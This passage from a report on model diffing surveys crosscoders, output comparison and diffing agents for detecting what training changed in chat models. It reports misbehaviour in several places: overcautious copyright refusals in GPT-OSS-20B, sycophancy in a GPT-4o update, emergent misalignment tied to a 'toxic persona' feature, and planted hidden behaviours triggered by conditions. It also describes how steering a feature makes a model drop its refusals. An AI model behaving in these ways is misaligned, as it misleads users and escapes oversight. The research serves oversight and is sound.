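Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the features capture what chat training changed, the output should move closer to the chat model's output. They measured the remaining gap as a KL divergence on 512 conversations.

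Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap between the two models over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens measured, where the models differ most. The researchers also split the 3,176 highest-scoring features in half and added one half at a time. The more chat-specific half closed 50% of the early gap, and the other half closed only 6%. In the original crosscoder, the top-scoring half did no better than the rest. When the researchers ranked its features by Latent Scaling instead, it almost matched the new version. The original crosscoder had captured about as much of the change, but its own scores ranked the wrong features highest.

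The test covers groups of about 1,600 features, so it doesn't show that any single feature does what its label suggests. Still, the labels give an overseer something close to a list of the situations that chat training taught the model to treat differently. One feature responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Several features concern refusal, each under different conditions. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, and another responds to a hostile remark about French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb. Other features respond when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information or asks for an answer of a certain length.

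About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. When the researchers used the chat model's activations only at those markers and the base model's everywhere else, they recovered as much of the behaviour as with the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly more. The Activation Difference Lens was run on ordinary web text, which has no such markers, and this may be one reason it found so little trace of chat training.

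The catalogue is incomplete, because the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference over whole answers as the part it captured. The method also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old concept that now responds to new inputs. The detailed results come from one layer of one small model, but the researchers found similar faults in the original method when they studied Llama 3 chat models and models trained for reasoning and medicine.

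### Preference training, and a behaviour with a known cause

Developers often keep adjusting a chat model after its first chat training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) used crosscoders to compare Gemma-2-9b-it, a larger Google chat model, with a version trained further by SimPO. This method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one. The paper sorted the features that distinguish the two models into categories and reported these changes:

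| Category of feature | Change after SimPO |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | +151.7% |
| Multilingual ability | +43.8% |
| Safety mechanisms | +32.8% |
| References to itself as a model | −44.1% |
| Managing hallucination (made-up facts) | −68.5% |

A leaderboard gives one score for all of this, so the breakdown shows an overseer where to look. The percentages describe features, so the last row doesn't mean that the model makes up 68.5% more facts. It is a reason for an overseer to test the factual accuracy of both versions.

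In their study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues went further and explained a behaviour. They used their dictionary of the original GPT-4o's features instead of a crosscoder. This kind of dictionary can show an existing concept growing stronger, but it has no feature for a new one.

In pre-training text, the "toxic persona" feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In a public collection of real chats, it responded to jailbreak prompts, especially those that tell the assistant to play a different character. Amplifying the feature made the model's answers sound like those quotations.

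This diff could explain something because the researchers already had a behaviour to test each candidate feature against. Vetter and colleagues did too, and they designed their comparison to cancel out changes due only to the subject of the training. A feature for medical vocabulary, for example, should rise after training on good medical advice as well as bad. They took the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject area, then chose among them by hand. They favoured labels that mentioned jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or a mocking tone, as well as weakened features for refusal and empathy. This selection could easily have dropped a harmful feature with an innocent label. After an ordinary product update, the overseer doesn't yet know which behaviour to measure, so they have to rely on this kind of sorting.

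### Models with different architectures

Sometimes the developer trains a new model with a different architecture instead of updating the old weights. The new model's activations are lists of a different length, so the old model's activations can't be subtracted from them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends crosscoders to this case. Anthropic presented the same project as a "diff" tool in March 2026.

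They first had to line up the models' tokens, because models may split the same text differently. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and "9", their software pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9". This worked for over 99% of the sample texts.

Standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features and overlook those that only one model has. To counter this, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model in advance and lets both models use the remaining 90%. It rebuilds each model's activation only from that model's own features and the shared ones. A feature reserved for Qwen therefore has a Llama direction of length zero by design, so the length score is no longer evidence that the feature really belongs to one model.

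Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen-based model from DeepSeek. The main findings were:

- **Qwen and DeepSeek:** a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Normally Qwen refuses to discuss the events of 4 June 1989. With the feature suppressed it answered, and with the feature amplified it produced propaganda.
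- **Llama:** a feature for American exceptionalism, which led to assertions of US superiority when amplified. Suppressing it had no clear effect.
- **GPT-OSS-20B:** a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplified, it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressed, it let the model attempt song lyrics, mostly invented ones.

The researchers had expected the political features from earlier work, but not the copyright feature.

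To check that a feature belonged to only one model, they trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate the feature's direction into the other model, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. All the main features scored 5, the maximum. In another test, on 30 prompts, the political features had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other.

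Anthropic reports that the Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five crosscoder runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Three of these runs repeated the main set-up with different random seeds, and the other two reserved less space for exclusive features. The American feature appeared in two of the three repeated runs, as did each of the narrower Qwen features on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. An overseer who trained only one crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference by chance.

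### How many of the flagged differences are real

False positives are the larger problem. In a simulation with known answers, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too. The researchers consider this acceptable for a screening tool, since someone can check a spurious finding but not a missed one.

In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, each model's reserved section held about 6,550 features. Of the combined total, more than 9,000 were active and had a clear description. Claude picked out 602 that might matter for safety, and 429 of these concerned violence, hacking or sexual content, which both models have learned about. Several topics, such as instructions for exploiting software, appeared in both reserved sections. The two models refused prompts on such topics in similar ways, and the researchers suspect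 that they may do the same job through different internal mechanisms. Five features from this comparison were highlighted, less than 1% of the 602.

The exclusivity score doesn't remove these cases. A random sample of features with the top score of 5 included hiking trails and winter storms for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. One of the researchers' examples suggests why. A Llama feature for floating islands made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The judge correctly called these effects completely different, and the feature scored 5. But Qwen has probably read about floating islands too, and the linear map may have failed to find its direction for them. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that one model represents the concept in a way the other doesn't, not that the other lacks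 it.

This work also takes a lot of compute. Collecting the activations took about a day on three high-end graphics processors, and training each crosscoder took another day on one. Labelling took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment.

### Comparing only the answers

It takes much less work to give both models the same prompts and have a language model describe how the answers differ. This is a large-scale on/off test, and it works for any two models an overseer can query, even without access to weights or activations.

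*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing how two models' answers differ. In both, the models answer 1,000 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One method has a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model uses tables more. The other feeds the answers to a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder, finds the features that fire more often on one model's answers and turns them into hypotheses.

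Each hypothesis was checked on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears in either answer, and accuracy is how often the hypothesis then names the right model. Earlier work merged these into one number, so very different hypotheses could get the same score. If a behaviour appears in 34 of 1,000 pairs of answers, always from the predicted model, the net count of correct minus incorrect predictions is 34. If it appears in all 1,000 pairs, and in the predicted model 517 times, the net count is also 34, but the hypothesis is barely better than chance.

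The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The language model's hypotheses were more general and covered things that the features did not capture. One test model, trained on risky financial advice, gave answers averaging 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original, and only the language model reported the difference. Both methods found the harmful advice. The hypothesis about harmful advice was right whenever it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%).

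The paper's experiments don't test whether comparing outputs works as well as comparing internals, though its title suggests that it does. The paper applied its sparse autoencoder only to the finished answers, never to the activations of the models it compared. None of the studies in this section ran both a crosscoder and an output comparison on the same pair of models.

They also studied a real update by comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and found undocumented changes. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and mathematical notation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

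### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts may never reveal a rare difference between two models. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind therefore built "diffing agents", which write their own prompts, send them to both models and follow up on what they see. Each agent has at most ten turns. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise.

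The team ran 50 agents on each of several pairs of Gemini models and asked another model to choose the most interesting findings. Those findings held up in spot checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to refusals about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while version 2.5 sometimes complied. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne.

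Two checks support the method. When the two models were identical, the agents seldom reported a difference. The team also used instructions to plant behaviours that appeared only under a certain condition, such as replying in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. One agent reported, almost exactly right, that the model switched back to English at about 180 characters. But overall the agents were better at finding the behaviour than the condition. The team warns that this may reflect its choice of examples, though it matches what Goel and colleagues found with models that describe their own updates.

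Having the earlier model for comparison also helped. For one test, the team changed how a model indented Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent with both models reported the change in indentation, but not that mentions of animals triggered it. An agent with only the changed model reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby, which may well be true but is unrelated to the change.

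### What each approach misses

Output comparison can't find a behaviour that doesn't appear in the answers. Both groups tried it on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman, and missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later found that no answer in their sample stated it, since few of the prompts gave the model a reason to. DeepMind's agents could have asked a question that might reveal it, such as what to wear to a wedding. They instead reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the speaker is an AI, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, though they didn't test this.

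A crosscoder can detect a concept in any text that evokes it, even if neither model would write about it. Each feature also comes with the passages that activate it, which are a starting point for finding the conditions for a behaviour. But the crosscoder doesn't estimate how often users will see a change, and it may have no feature for a change as simple as shorter answers. A sensible way to combine the approaches is to use the features to choose prompts. For example, someone who saw a copyright feature in a new model could ask both models for song lyrics and count the refusals.

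The DFC probably would not have flagged the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, though Anthropic suggests it might have. Its reserved sections are for features that only one model has, and the earlier GPT-4o could presumably flatter people too, so the update probably strengthened something that both versions shared. In one check, Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen through the shared features. They also report that in early experiments the method worked poorly for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, which this update would have required.

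Comparing outputs looks better suited to that case, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations and some testers had already sensed it. With enough prompts in which people describe their doubts and plans, the comparison would probably have listed the flattery, though among many entries about tone and layout. Someone at OpenAI would still have had to decide that it should stop the release.
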